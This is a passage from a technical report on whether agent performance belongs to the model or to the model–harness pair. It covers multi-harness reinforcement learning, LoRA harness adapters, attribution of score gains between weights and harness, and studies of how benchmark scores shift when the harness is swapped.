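J̄(θ) = w₁J(θ, h₁) + w₂J(θ, h₂) + … + wₙJ(θ, hₙ),

where each w is the share of rollouts that come from that harness. A habit that pays off in only one harness, such as calling a tool by its particular name, raises one term of the sum. Reading a file before editing it, or running the tests before stopping, raises nearly all of them, so the trainer reinforces it more consistently.

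This reasoning has a gap. The harness is usually obvious from the prompt, so a large enough network could learn a separate routine for each one. It would then score well on J̄ but still fail in a new harness. Finding out whether training in many harnesses produces general skills or a collection of harness-specific ones therefore requires experiments with harnesses that were absent from training.

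Agent Lightning, a framework by He and colleagues, trains models in existing harnesses without modifying them. It uses a gateway, a small program between the harness and the model, that copies every request and reply to the trainer. After each update, the gateway sends requests to the model with the new weights. The framework has about 3,500 lines of code. rLLM, another open-source framework, supports more than ten command-line harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and uses the same agent code for training and evaluation. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, hosted by Hugging Face, covers training open models inside such harnesses.

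The trainer needs more from the gateway than the text of each reply. It needs the exact tokens and the probability that the model gave each one when it wrote it. By the time a long rollout ends, the trainer may already have changed the weights. A common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), corrects for this with a ratio:

ρ = (probability of the token now) / (probability when the model wrote it).

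Each token then contributes the smaller of ρA and ρ′A to the objective, where A is the credit that the rollout earned, positive or negative, and ρ′ is ρ limited to a narrow band around 1. For example, if a token in a successful rollout, with A = 1, had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.30 now, the ratio ρ is 1.5. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, the token contributes only 1.2, and making it still more likely adds nothing. This cap keeps the trainer from changing the model too much based on old rollouts. The trainer needs the recorded probability to calculate the ratio.

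### What carries over to a new harness

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares two models that both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and trained on the same tasks with the same recipe. One trained only in the ZeroClaw harness, and the other trained in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The scores are percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt on ClawEval, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

| Harnesses used in training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
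|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone raised the score by 42% in ZeroClaw, 29% in OpenClaw and 38% in Codex. Transfer looks weaker in absolute terms, with gains of 13.5, 3.3 and 4.6 points respectively. If a score is the model's contribution multiplied by the harness's, as with the imaginary agent that finds and then reads a document, a better model should raise the score by the same proportion in every harness. Applying ZeroClaw's 42% gain to the other two predicts scores of 16.1 in OpenClaw and 17.3 in Codex, not far from the actual results. On this reading, the model improved in a general way, and the other two harnesses turned less of that improvement into points.

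The last row does not fit that reading. After training in all three harnesses, the model's score rose to 2.7 times its starting value in Codex and 1.5 times in ZeroClaw. Something the model learned in Codex helped far more there than elsewhere. The model also scored 2.5 points higher in ZeroClaw than the one trained only in ZeroClaw, so experience in the other harnesses helped there too. But it was trained in every harness in the table, so its scores cannot show how well it would perform in a fourth.

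In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B model that had already learned from demonstrations on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 software tasks, collected in the harnesses Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in those four harnesses and in a fifth, minimal harness that they had held back from this training.

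Le and colleagues also compared two ways of assigning credit. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed in harness A and all four fail in harness B. If the trainer compares attempts only within one harness, as CoHARL does, every attempt equals its group's average and gets zero credit. If the trainer pools the harnesses, the average and the standard deviation are both 1/2. The trainer subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so successes get +1 and failures get −1. Pooling lets the model learn from attempts that would otherwise get no credit, but part of what it learns may be that A has better tools. The researchers found slight evidence of this. From the pooled credit alone, they could guess which harness an attempt came from 4.48 points more often than by chance, but they could not do so from credit assigned within each harness.

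Neither method raised success much. Across the four training harnesses, average success rose by 0.48 points with separate credit and by 0.77 with pooled credit. In the fifth harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13, and neither differed reliably from zero. Average success varied far more between the four training harnesses, from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands. These results count against the hope that training on several harnesses reliably makes the harness matter less, but they are poor evidence about transfer because there was so little improvement to transfer. The model solved only about 6% of the tasks, and its training replayed a fixed set of old attempts. When Le and colleagues collected fresh attempts once, halfway through training, the result barely changed.

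*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and Hao, 2026) reports more encouraging results from deliberately varied harnesses. The researchers built harnesses from interchangeable components and trained models on a small, balanced selection of the combinations. If the instructions, tools and context management each had three versions, for example, there would be 27 possible harnesses, but nine well-chosen ones would include every pairing of versions from two different components. The models improved in combinations they had not trained in and in outside harnesses whose internal workings the trainer could not observe. In those outside harnesses, they also beat models trained in a single complex harness.

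What a model learns in several harnesses can also transfer back to one. In *Harness-S* (2026), the trainer uses a pool of specialised "sibling" harnesses only when every attempt in the base harness fails, and the model learns from the attempts made there. The resulting model does better in the base harness than one trained in that harness alone. Similarly, the small model in Ye and colleagues' experiments kept its new behaviour after the specialised harness was removed. Commercial developers often combine training in several harnesses with training in one. The Laguna developers included attempts from OpenHands, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent in supervised training, which improved generalisation in their internal tests. They then ran reinforcement learning in their own production harness.

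### When tools or tasks change after training

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the set-up changes after training. (They are not the group behind WHALE.) They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on the coffee table, with 3,553 tasks for training and 274 for testing. They turned each action into a tool call, so that "go to drawer 1" became Go(receptacle="drawer 1"), and varied three things.

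- **The harness.** The sparse version described each tool in one line. The middle version also listed, at every step, the tools that would work at that moment. The rich version added full descriptions of when to use each tool and a note of what the agent was carrying.
- **The tools.** The original set had 13. In a mild change, every tool and parameter got a new name. In a stronger change, Kim, Choi and colleagues also merged the 13 into five, so that moving to a drawer became ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1").
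- **The tasks.** They sorted the chores into easy, medium and hard by the number of steps required.

Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, were trained with GRPO and with a variant called GiGPO. GiGPO also compares individual steps, so it can separate the good decisions in a long attempt from the bad ones.

Richer harnesses generally produced better agents. With GRPO, the 3B model trained in the rich harness beat the 7B model trained in the sparse one by 14.1 points. Adding the richer harness only after training was much less effective. For the 7B model with GRPO, this scored 20.7 points lower than training in the middle harness from the start, and 22.5 points lower than training in the rich one.

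Further training in the new harness closed only part of this gap. The 3B model, trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness, scored 67.6% when moved to the rich one. Training it in the rich harness for another 20% of the original budget raised its score to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below a model trained there throughout. For the middle harness, the same extra training helped less, raising the score from 69.3% to 71.5% and leaving a gap of 11.7 points.

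This is more direct evidence of coupling than Yu and colleagues' reversal, because here the same weights were moved from one harness to another. Kim, Choi and colleagues conclude that developers cannot treat harness design and post-training as separate choices.

For the 7B model trained with GiGPO, the stronger change of tools reduced performance the most. Each agent kept the harness it had trained in, updated for the five merged tools.

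| Harness | Fall in success rate (points) | Malformed tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 47.8 | 81.2% |
| Middle | 45.2 | 75.1% |
| Rich | 17.3 | 4.3% |

With GRPO in the sparse harness, the 7B model fell to 2.7%, below the 13.5% it scored without any post-training. Training in a single harness had therefore made the weights less portable. The agents often attempted a sensible action in a form the new harness did not accept. For example, instead of the new call for moving, one produced GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1"), a tool that was in neither the old set nor the new one.

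The results were similar when the tasks changed. Kim, Choi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on the hard chores, which involve two objects, and tested it on all the chores. With GiGPO, it scored 28.8% in the sparse harness and 73.4% in the rich one. On chores that involve cooling something, the scores were 0.0% and 51.4%. The overall difference was smaller with GRPO, which scored 33.1% in the sparse harness and 50.6% in the rich one.

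These results count against the view that the model is the unit, but do not refute it. They show that weights can depend heavily on the harness they trained in, but also that this dependence varies with how the developer trained. One model trained in a single harness still performed fairly well when all the tool names were changed. A possible explanation is that with one-line descriptions the model could succeed by memorising the tool names, while fuller descriptions gave it a reason to read them. The experiment does not isolate this effect, because the rich harness also reported what the agent was carrying and was still attached during the test. Some of the robustness may have come from that help rather than from the weights.

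The evidence is also limited because the simulator supplied the list of usable tools, which a harness for ordinary software could not always do, and because both models are small and several generations old. Kim, Choi and colleagues repeated the change of tools in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and saw the same pattern. The GiGPO model trained in the less informative harness dropped from 54.7% to 33.5%.

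### Harness adapters

If a model needs some training for each harness, the developer might confine that training to a small, removable part. Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026), published in November, presented a way to do this. According to the announcement, as quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), the team froze the weights of Qwen3.8-27B and trained a separate add-on for each of three harnesses (pi, Hermes Agent and OpenCode), using reinforcement learning "inside the harness itself".

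The add-on is a LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. A neural network consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. The adapter leaves each original matrix W alone and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA.

B is tall and narrow, with r columns, and A is short and wide, with r rows. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. With r = 32, B and A together hold 320,000, or about 1.3% as many. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly.

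Local Model Watch's *「Qwen3.8-27B-pi-adapted」コード・端末操作特化LoRAアダプター* (2026) reports details from the pi adapter's model card. The adapter uses r = 32 and α = 64 and corrects matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. The reward was the result of each task's checker plus a small bonus for efficient tool use. Training stopped after 191 of a planned 1,000 steps, and the team released the version from step 160.

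On 51 hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, the success rate in pi rose from 39.2% to 64.7%. The adapted model solved 15 tasks that the base model had failed, and failed two that the base model had solved. On 86 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 55.8%. The team used some of the Terminal-Bench tasks to choose which version to release, but the gain was almost the same on the other 68. In one example, the base model repeated searches and reran code snippets until it reached the 100-step limit. The adapted model found the right function, edited it, ran the tests and fixed the last failing case in eight tool calls.

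A defender of the one-system view will point out that these gains required training inside pi, and that the team made a separate adapter for each harness. A customer runs the frozen weights θ, a correction Δ made for harness h, and h itself, or (θ + Δₕ, h) in the notation for pairs. That looks like a jointly trained pair. The fit may even extend to the message format, since users have to select a particular version of the programming interface because the team neither trained nor evaluated the adapter with the alternative.

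A defender of the model can reply that θ is the same in all three cases and that everything specific to pi is in a part that a user can remove. A result in the card also favours this reading. The base model, with no adapter but with private reasoning at its highest setting, scored 64.7% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks and 54.2% on Terminal-Bench, about the same as the adapted model without private reasoning. The ability to solve these tasks in pi was therefore already in the frozen weights, and the adapter let the model use it with far less output. On SWE-bench Pro, the median output per task was 7,900 tokens with the adapter and 34,400 with the long reasoning.

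It is uncertain how much of that economy is specific to pi. The team trained the adapter on software and command-line tasks and evaluated it in pi, so the scores reflect both skill at the tasks and familiarity with the harness. Running the pi adapter in OpenCode, and the OpenCode adapter in pi, would separate the two. 林 reported that the team also merged the three adapters into a single "super adapter" meant to work in all three harnesses. If the merged version keeps most of the gains from the separate adapters, then much of what they learned was common to the three harnesses, which strengthens the case for keeping the model as the unit. If it loses much of them, the adapters mostly learned the peculiarities of each harness.

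The adapter's small size is weaker evidence than it seems, because its corrections run throughout the network and a small correction can change behaviour a great deal. Not every attempt to fit a model to a harness succeeds. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* describes training an earlier Qwen model on examples to make it more fluent in coding harnesses. In Pi, the base model remained the best. The retrained version broke some problems down better and checked its work more, but it tended to explore for too long and run out of time, much like Yu and colleagues' payroll agent.

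### Is independence from any one harness enough?

A model trained in twenty harnesses might still rely on conventions that all twenty share, such as a command line, files that the agent can edit and error messages in plain English. Nobody has shown that such a model would cope with a harness that lacked them, and the ALFWorld results suggest that even merging familiar tools can make an agent fail.

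Defenders of the model can answer that the same is true of most skills. A driver who has driven many cars can drive an unfamiliar one, though perhaps not one with the pedals reversed, and people still credit the skill to the driver. On this view, a model should be judged by how well it performs in the harnesses it is likely to be used in. It does not have to behave identically in all of them, because a capable agent should work differently when it has different tools. Defenders can therefore accept the finding by Le and colleagues that switching harness changed how often the same model searched, edited and ran tests far more than reinforcement learning did.

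However, engineers design new harnesses with existing models in mind. leehanchung notes that Anthropic's harness for long-running work keeps its records in plain text files and the project's version history, which models already know how to read and write. Each new model would have to learn a custom memory system. Some of the portability that people credit to the weights may therefore come from engineers building harnesses that current models can handle. If so, models and harnesses are adapting to each other across the industry, even where nobody trains a particular pair together.

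A model that works in most ordinary harnesses still differs from one that works only in its own. The ALFWorld agent that called GoToDiningTable had chosen an intelligible action but expressed it in the wrong format. A few lines of code could translate such calls, and if that restored the agent's performance, it would be reasonable to say that the household skill was already in the weights. The one-system view would describe the same repair as refitting the harness to the model. That description seems strained for a renamed tool, because the repair is small and requires no training. It is more persuasive for the agents that moved to a richer harness and still lagged behind those trained there from the start, even after additional training equal to a fifth of the original amount.

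## The case for choosing the unit by the question

A third view is that no single unit serves every purpose, because people who ask how good an agent is want to know different things. Defenders of the pair and defenders of the model are both looking for one unit that does.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the four-point gap is evidence about the models, though only in that harness. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the gap is between two complete agents, and either the model or the harness could be responsible. Zhu and colleagues compare this to motor racing. Engineers can measure an engine on a test bench, while a lap time measures the car, driver, tyres and strategy together. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap does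 not show that the engine is better.

On this view, anyone who wants a number should first say which question it answers. Three common questions call for different quantities:

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| What could these weights do within a given budget? | The highest J(θ, h) over a stated set of harnesses |
| What does this product do? | J(θ, h) for the weights and harness that customers get |
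| What caused an improvement? | A comparison of J across old and new versions of both parts |

### What the weights could do

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights cannot know which harnesses other people will build for it. The relevant quantity is

C(θ) = max J(θ, h), over every h in H that costs at most B per task,

where H is the set of harnesses that the evaluator tries and B is the budget. If the weights score 48, 55 and 61 in three harnesses, C is 61, or 55 if the last harness costs too much to run.

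Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, use a maximum of this kind, without the budget. They ran several models in four harnesses, including OpenCode and Codex. For each benchmark, they divided a model's score in each harness by its best score in any of them. A "fit" of 80 means that the model reached 80% of its best, averaged over the benchmarks. They counted runs that ended abnormally as zero, even if the agent had completed the task.

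Adding a harness to H can raise C but never lower it, so the maximum over four harnesses may fall well short of what the model could do with a fifth. Chance, however, inflates the measured maximum. Suppose four harnesses each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tests each on its own 100 tasks. The highest of the four scores will average about 55%. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and scoring it on another removes this bias. The evaluator also has to exclude harnesses that do the task themselves, as Kim and colleagues did when they banned harnesses that find chess moves.

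The weights with the highest maximum score across harnesses can also differ from those with the highest average. Suppose model A scores 60 in each of two harnesses, while model B scores 80 in one and 20 in the other. A company that will build a harness around its model should prefer B, but one whose customers bring their own harnesses may prefer A, which averages 60 against B's 50. Chen and colleagues train one set of weights in many harnesses, and they do not assume that the best weights for the training mixture are also the best with the harness they finally deploy.

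Rankings of models by their average across harnesses are less dependable than rankings of model–harness pairs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 30,000 rollouts from nine benchmarks. It estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means a ranking would hold up better under new conditions. Depending on the benchmark, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for pairs and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. A model's unusually good result in one harness is useful for choosing a pair, but it counts as error when ranking models in general.

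Testing on more tasks does little to fix this. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

V(model) / [V(model) + V(pairing)/n],

where V(model) is the variance between models, V(pairing) is the variance that comes from particular pairings, and n is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. On Hardy and colleagues' benchmarks, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1.

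### What the product does

A company choosing a coding agent needs J for the pair it would buy. It does not need to know how much the model and the harness each contribute, and it may learn almost nothing about that from the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a tool-use benchmark on which mean scores in a production harness were 97.5. A script that followed fixed rules, with no language model, scored 96.8. Two unrelated models, one with about ten times as many parameters as the other, received identical scores. The 97.5 may still accurately reflect how the product performs on those tasks, but it is useless for comparing the models.

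The buyer also has to decide what R, the score for a single run, should measure. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, changing the harness moved the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. If R measures only success, a buyer might conclude that the harness hardly matters, even though it could greatly change the token bill.

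Some harness components improve a product without raising its success rate. In a simulated retail service, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, added a final check in which the model reviewed the last few messages and could reject the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. The check ran after the work was over, so it could not change the success rate. They also tested written plans for each task, which raised success by about 7 points over shuffled text of the same length. The check is worth more than the plans only when accepting a wrong result does enough harm.

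### What caused an improvement

Suppose a developer releases new weights and a new harness together, and the agent's score rises from 40 to 70. To find out why, the developer also tests the new weights with the old harness and the old weights with the new harness.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40 | 45 |
| New weights | 50 | 70 |

If the weights change first, the score rises from 40 to 50 and then to 70, so the weights account for 10 points and the harness for 20. If the harness changes first, the score rises from 40 to 45 and then to 70, so the harness accounts for 5 points and the weights for 25. Both splits come from the same table, which gives no reason to prefer either order.

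Banks face the same difficulty when they explain why a forecast has changed. The conventional method replaces the old inputs with new ones one at a time, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that the order can materially change the credit each input receives. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's credit over every possible order. In the invented example, it credits the weights with (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5 points and the harness with (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5.

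The average hides a choice. Changing only the weights adds 10 points and changing only the harness adds 5, which leaves 15 of the 30 points unexplained. Those 15 points are the interaction effect:

70 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 15.

The 15 points beyond the sum of the separate gains appear only when both the weights and the harness are new. The Shapley value gives half of these points to each part, which is a reasonable convention, but the scores do not show that half belongs to the weights. Multiplying the gains instead of adding them does not remove the problem. The new weights raise the old score of 40 by 25% and the new harness raises it by 12.5%, which gives a predicted score of 56.25, well below the actual 70.

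*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) instead divides the variation between scores into parts for the model, the harness and their interaction. Applied to the four scores in the table, this method assigns 59% of the variation to the model, 30% to the harness and 11% to the interaction. The interaction makes up a much larger share of the improvement, one half, because the two calculations measure different things.

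"How much of the improvement came from the model?" therefore has no unique answer here. Narrower questions do:

- A customer who keeps the old harness gains 10 points from the new weights.
- A customer who has the new pair would lose 25 points by going back to the old weights.
- The same customer would lose 20 points by going back to the old harness instead.

The two losses add up to 45 points, more than the whole improvement, because reverting either part also loses the 15 points that depend on both.

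In WHALE's mathematics runs, too, harness search helped very little until the weights had changed. Those results can't be put in a table like this one, though, because the joint run produced different weights and a different harness from the separate runs. In other cases the parts interact so little that the order hardly matters. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides a search agent's work into four roles and fills each role with the model from either before or after reinforcement learning. With one small Qwen model, using the trained version for all four roles raised the score on a set of factual questions by 29.4 points. Using it only for the reasoning role raised the score by 18.8 points, and that role's Shapley value was 20.6. Better reasoning therefore accounts for about 20 points by either calculation.

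### When the parts can be studied separately

Even if the unit depends on the question, there should be some limit on where people may draw the boundary. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers a useful test in its discussion of when a complicated system can be understood part by part.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but each room contains cubicles with thin partitions that let heat through easily. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, each room is at nearly one temperature, although the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Over the first few hours, an engineer could study each room on its own. After that, one thermometer per room would be enough to track the building's temperature.

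Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that the ties within each part are much stronger than the ties between parts. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate. For example, a room's temperature depends on the overall temperature of the room next door, not on the temperature of each cubicle in it.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) uses this idea to discuss organisations of language-model agents. Applying the idea to the line between one model and its harness is this report's own extension. The fit is loose because Simon described flows of heat over time, and the evidence about agents is mostly test scores.

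During a run, the model and the harness clearly fail the test, because each responds to the other on every pass through the loop. The test is more informative about changes between versions. In the invented example, the two are strongly coupled, because the benefit of the new weights depends heavily on which harness they run in. If the new pair had scored 56 instead of 70, the weights would have added 10 or 11 points and the harness 5 or 6, depending on which was changed first. Separate teams could then have improved the two parts with little need to consult each other.

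The test may also put the boundary inside the harness rather than between the harness and the model. For the household agents that failed when their tools were merged, the tool definitions may be tied more closely to the weights than to the rest of the harness. It would then make sense to group the tool definitions with the weights and treat the control code separately.

Simon's point about the long run applies to training. If a harness influenced the weights only in aggregate, the model would learn general habits but not particular tool names. The household agents had learned the tool names too. A model trained in many harnesses may therefore pass the test more easily than one trained in a single harness.

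A buyer can ignore near-decomposability, because testing the finished product gives its score however strongly the model and harness interact. It matters to people who want to work out how much each part contributes to that score, or to predict how the same weights will perform in another harness.

### Choosing the flattering unit

A unit that depends on the question could let developers choose whichever one makes them look best. The developer in the example could advertise a 30-point improvement to customers who will gain only 10 points in their own harnesses. If asked whether the new weights are dangerous, it could test them in the old harness and report 50 instead of 70. It could also choose a large set H to make the model look capable, or a small one to make it look harmless.

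The reply is that evaluators must declare the question and the harness before they run the test. Zhu and colleagues ask them to state what they are comparing, which components stay fixed, which belong to the competitors and which will vary. They want leaderboards to keep separate tracks for models and complete agents. (ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks, already reports scores under two conditions.)

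Insisting on a single unit also wouldn't stop developers from presenting their results favorably, since a developer who always reports on "the model" still has to pick a harness and may not say which. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that people read the same published score in three incompatible ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of progress on the benchmark and as a fact about the agent. Only the last is well defined without further information. They would require evaluators who compare models to disclose the harness, and either to use the same one for every model or to vary it systematically.

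A developer that declares its harness in advance cannot choose it after seeing the scores, but can still choose a convenient question. The people who will rely on the answer should therefore set the question. For example, a buyer with its own harness should ask for results in that harness.

A declared harness can still favour some models over others, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and it will eventually need updating. They suggest running a few established agents or models in both the old and the new harness. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking holds, the benchmark's maintainers can link the two series of results. Otherwise they should report them separately. The check's reliability depends on which established agents or models are chosen, because a newer model may respond to the changed harness quite differently.

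## How much results change when the harness is swapped

Whether evaluators can judge a model apart from its harness depends partly on how scores change when the harness is swapped. If a new harness barely changes scores, or raises every model's score by the same amount, models will rank the same way in any harness, and evaluators can compare them using just one. If the best harness differs from model to model, a ranking from one harness may not hold in another. Researchers have tested this by keeping the model fixed and swapping the harness. Their results look contradictory, since some studies found differences of about one point and others found more than thirty.

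An invented example shows what to look for.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 52 | 62 | 57 |
| Average | 61 | 61 | 61 |

The harnesses tie on average, so someone who read only the bottom row would conclude that the harness does not matter. But A leads B by 18 points in harness 1 and trails it by 2 in harness 2. To put a number on this, predict each score from the averages alone. Model A is 4 points above the overall average of 61, and harness 1 is exactly at it, so A should score 65 in harness 1. It scores 70. The other three scores also miss their predictions by 5 points, two of them downwards. Statisticians call each miss an interaction residual:

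residual = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average.

In a table with two models and two harnesses, the residual is a quarter of the interaction effect, as defined in the invented example of new weights and a new harness. Here the interaction effect is 70 − 60 − 52 + 62 = 20.

Now suppose B had scored 62 in harness 1 and 52 in harness 2. Harness 1 would be 10 points better for both models, A would lead by 8 points in either, and every residual would be zero. The choice of harness would matter a good deal to a customer but would not change the ranking of the models. The average gap between harnesses, whether large or small, is therefore not enough to support or refute the one-system view.

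### Small differences

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, mostly uses two generic harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with 50% success. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Only the top-rated action runs. Sceptics suspected that both harnesses underestimated what the models could do, because so much work had gone into the Claude Code and Codex harnesses. In February 2026 METR therefore published a comparison of its generic harnesses with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex, running GPT-5.

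Neither native harness did significantly better than the one it was compared with. When METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed its result. Some of the failures came from using a product built for interactive work in a test with no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to commit its changes.

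This is decent evidence that evaluators can do without native harnesses, but weaker evidence that the choice of harness doesn't matter. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, and the comparison used the harness that suited each model. METR also doubted only that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, would more than double the time horizon in Codex, so the gain could still be quite large.

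*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found a similar average on 80 private software tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on each task twice, once in the model developer's own ("native") harness and once in deepagents, a generic harness. The native harness scored 1.25 points lower with Opus 4.8 (48.8% against 50.0%) and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5 (55.6% against 54.4%). The 95% intervals for these differences run from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus 4.8 and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so the native harness could still be several points better or worse with either model.

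The Opus average also hides two opposite results. On the 61 tasks that involved changing an existing code repository, the native harness did 9.0 points worse. On the 19 programming-contest problems, it did 23.7 points better. Weighted by the number of tasks, these almost cancel:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2.

A pool with twice as many contest problems would have shown a clear native advantage. When Arjmandi randomly shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks, a contrast this strong appeared only about 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small sample. Both harnesses solved every contest problem with GPT-5.5, so the pattern could not have appeared for that model.

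In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) make the most careful case that swapping the harness has only small effects. They point out that agents rarely score the same twice, so a difference between two harnesses means little until it is compared with the difference between two runs of the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and repeated at least some runs for every model.

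On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, two runs of the same model had different results on about 13% of the tasks (the median over pairs of runs), whether they used the same harness or different ones. Runs of different models in the same harness had different results on about 26%. Harnesses also didn't seem to have particular tasks on which they reliably did better. For two Qwen models, Liu and Han identified the tasks that only one of a pair of harnesses solved in each of two rounds of testing. The same harness solved the task both times in five cases, and the other harness solved it the second time in seven.

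Four of the models were run on 445 more tasks to get tighter estimates. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the 90% interval put the difference within 5 points. Averaged over the four models, the scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code begins every request with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and mini-SWE-agent with about 800.

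One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, with which OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. The other was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, where OpenCode did better, solving 27 of 45 in both runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Liu and Han could partly explain Qwen's deficit. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of Qwen's attempts in OpenCode, 33 of which failed. When they raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

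Even the study that found the smallest average effect from swapping harnesses found that the same harness was the worst choice for one model and the best for another.

### Large differences

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post, describes the best-known large effect. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had been testing models on CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. To compare models fairly, the team ran them all in its own generic harness, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code.

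| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, lower than Opus 4.1, but 78% in Claude Code, far ahead of Opus 4.1. The team later corrected some grading errors, which raised the 78% to 95%, but the 95% shouldn't be compared with the 42%, which comes from the original grading. The team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, and wrote that the day when this assumption fails "might be here".

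It offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The Sonnet results do not fit the tuning explanation very well. If Anthropic had tuned only the newer generation, Sonnet 4.5 should have gained much more from the switch than Sonnet 4, but it gained 18 points and Sonnet 4 gained 14. Neither explanation accounts for much on its own, and the benchmark is so small that the agent failed only two tasks when it scored 95%.

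*When Agents Fail* (Zhang et al.) also found that rankings reversed. It tested four models in four harnesses on 45 software tasks, repeating each task four times. The scores below are average percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 |

DeepSeek's model leads MiniMax M3 by about 6 points in Codex and trails it by about 31 in OpenCode. The residuals are 9 points, almost twice those of the invented example. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over a long context, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0 in Codex and 21.0 in OpenCode, so Codex is not a poor fit for it in general.

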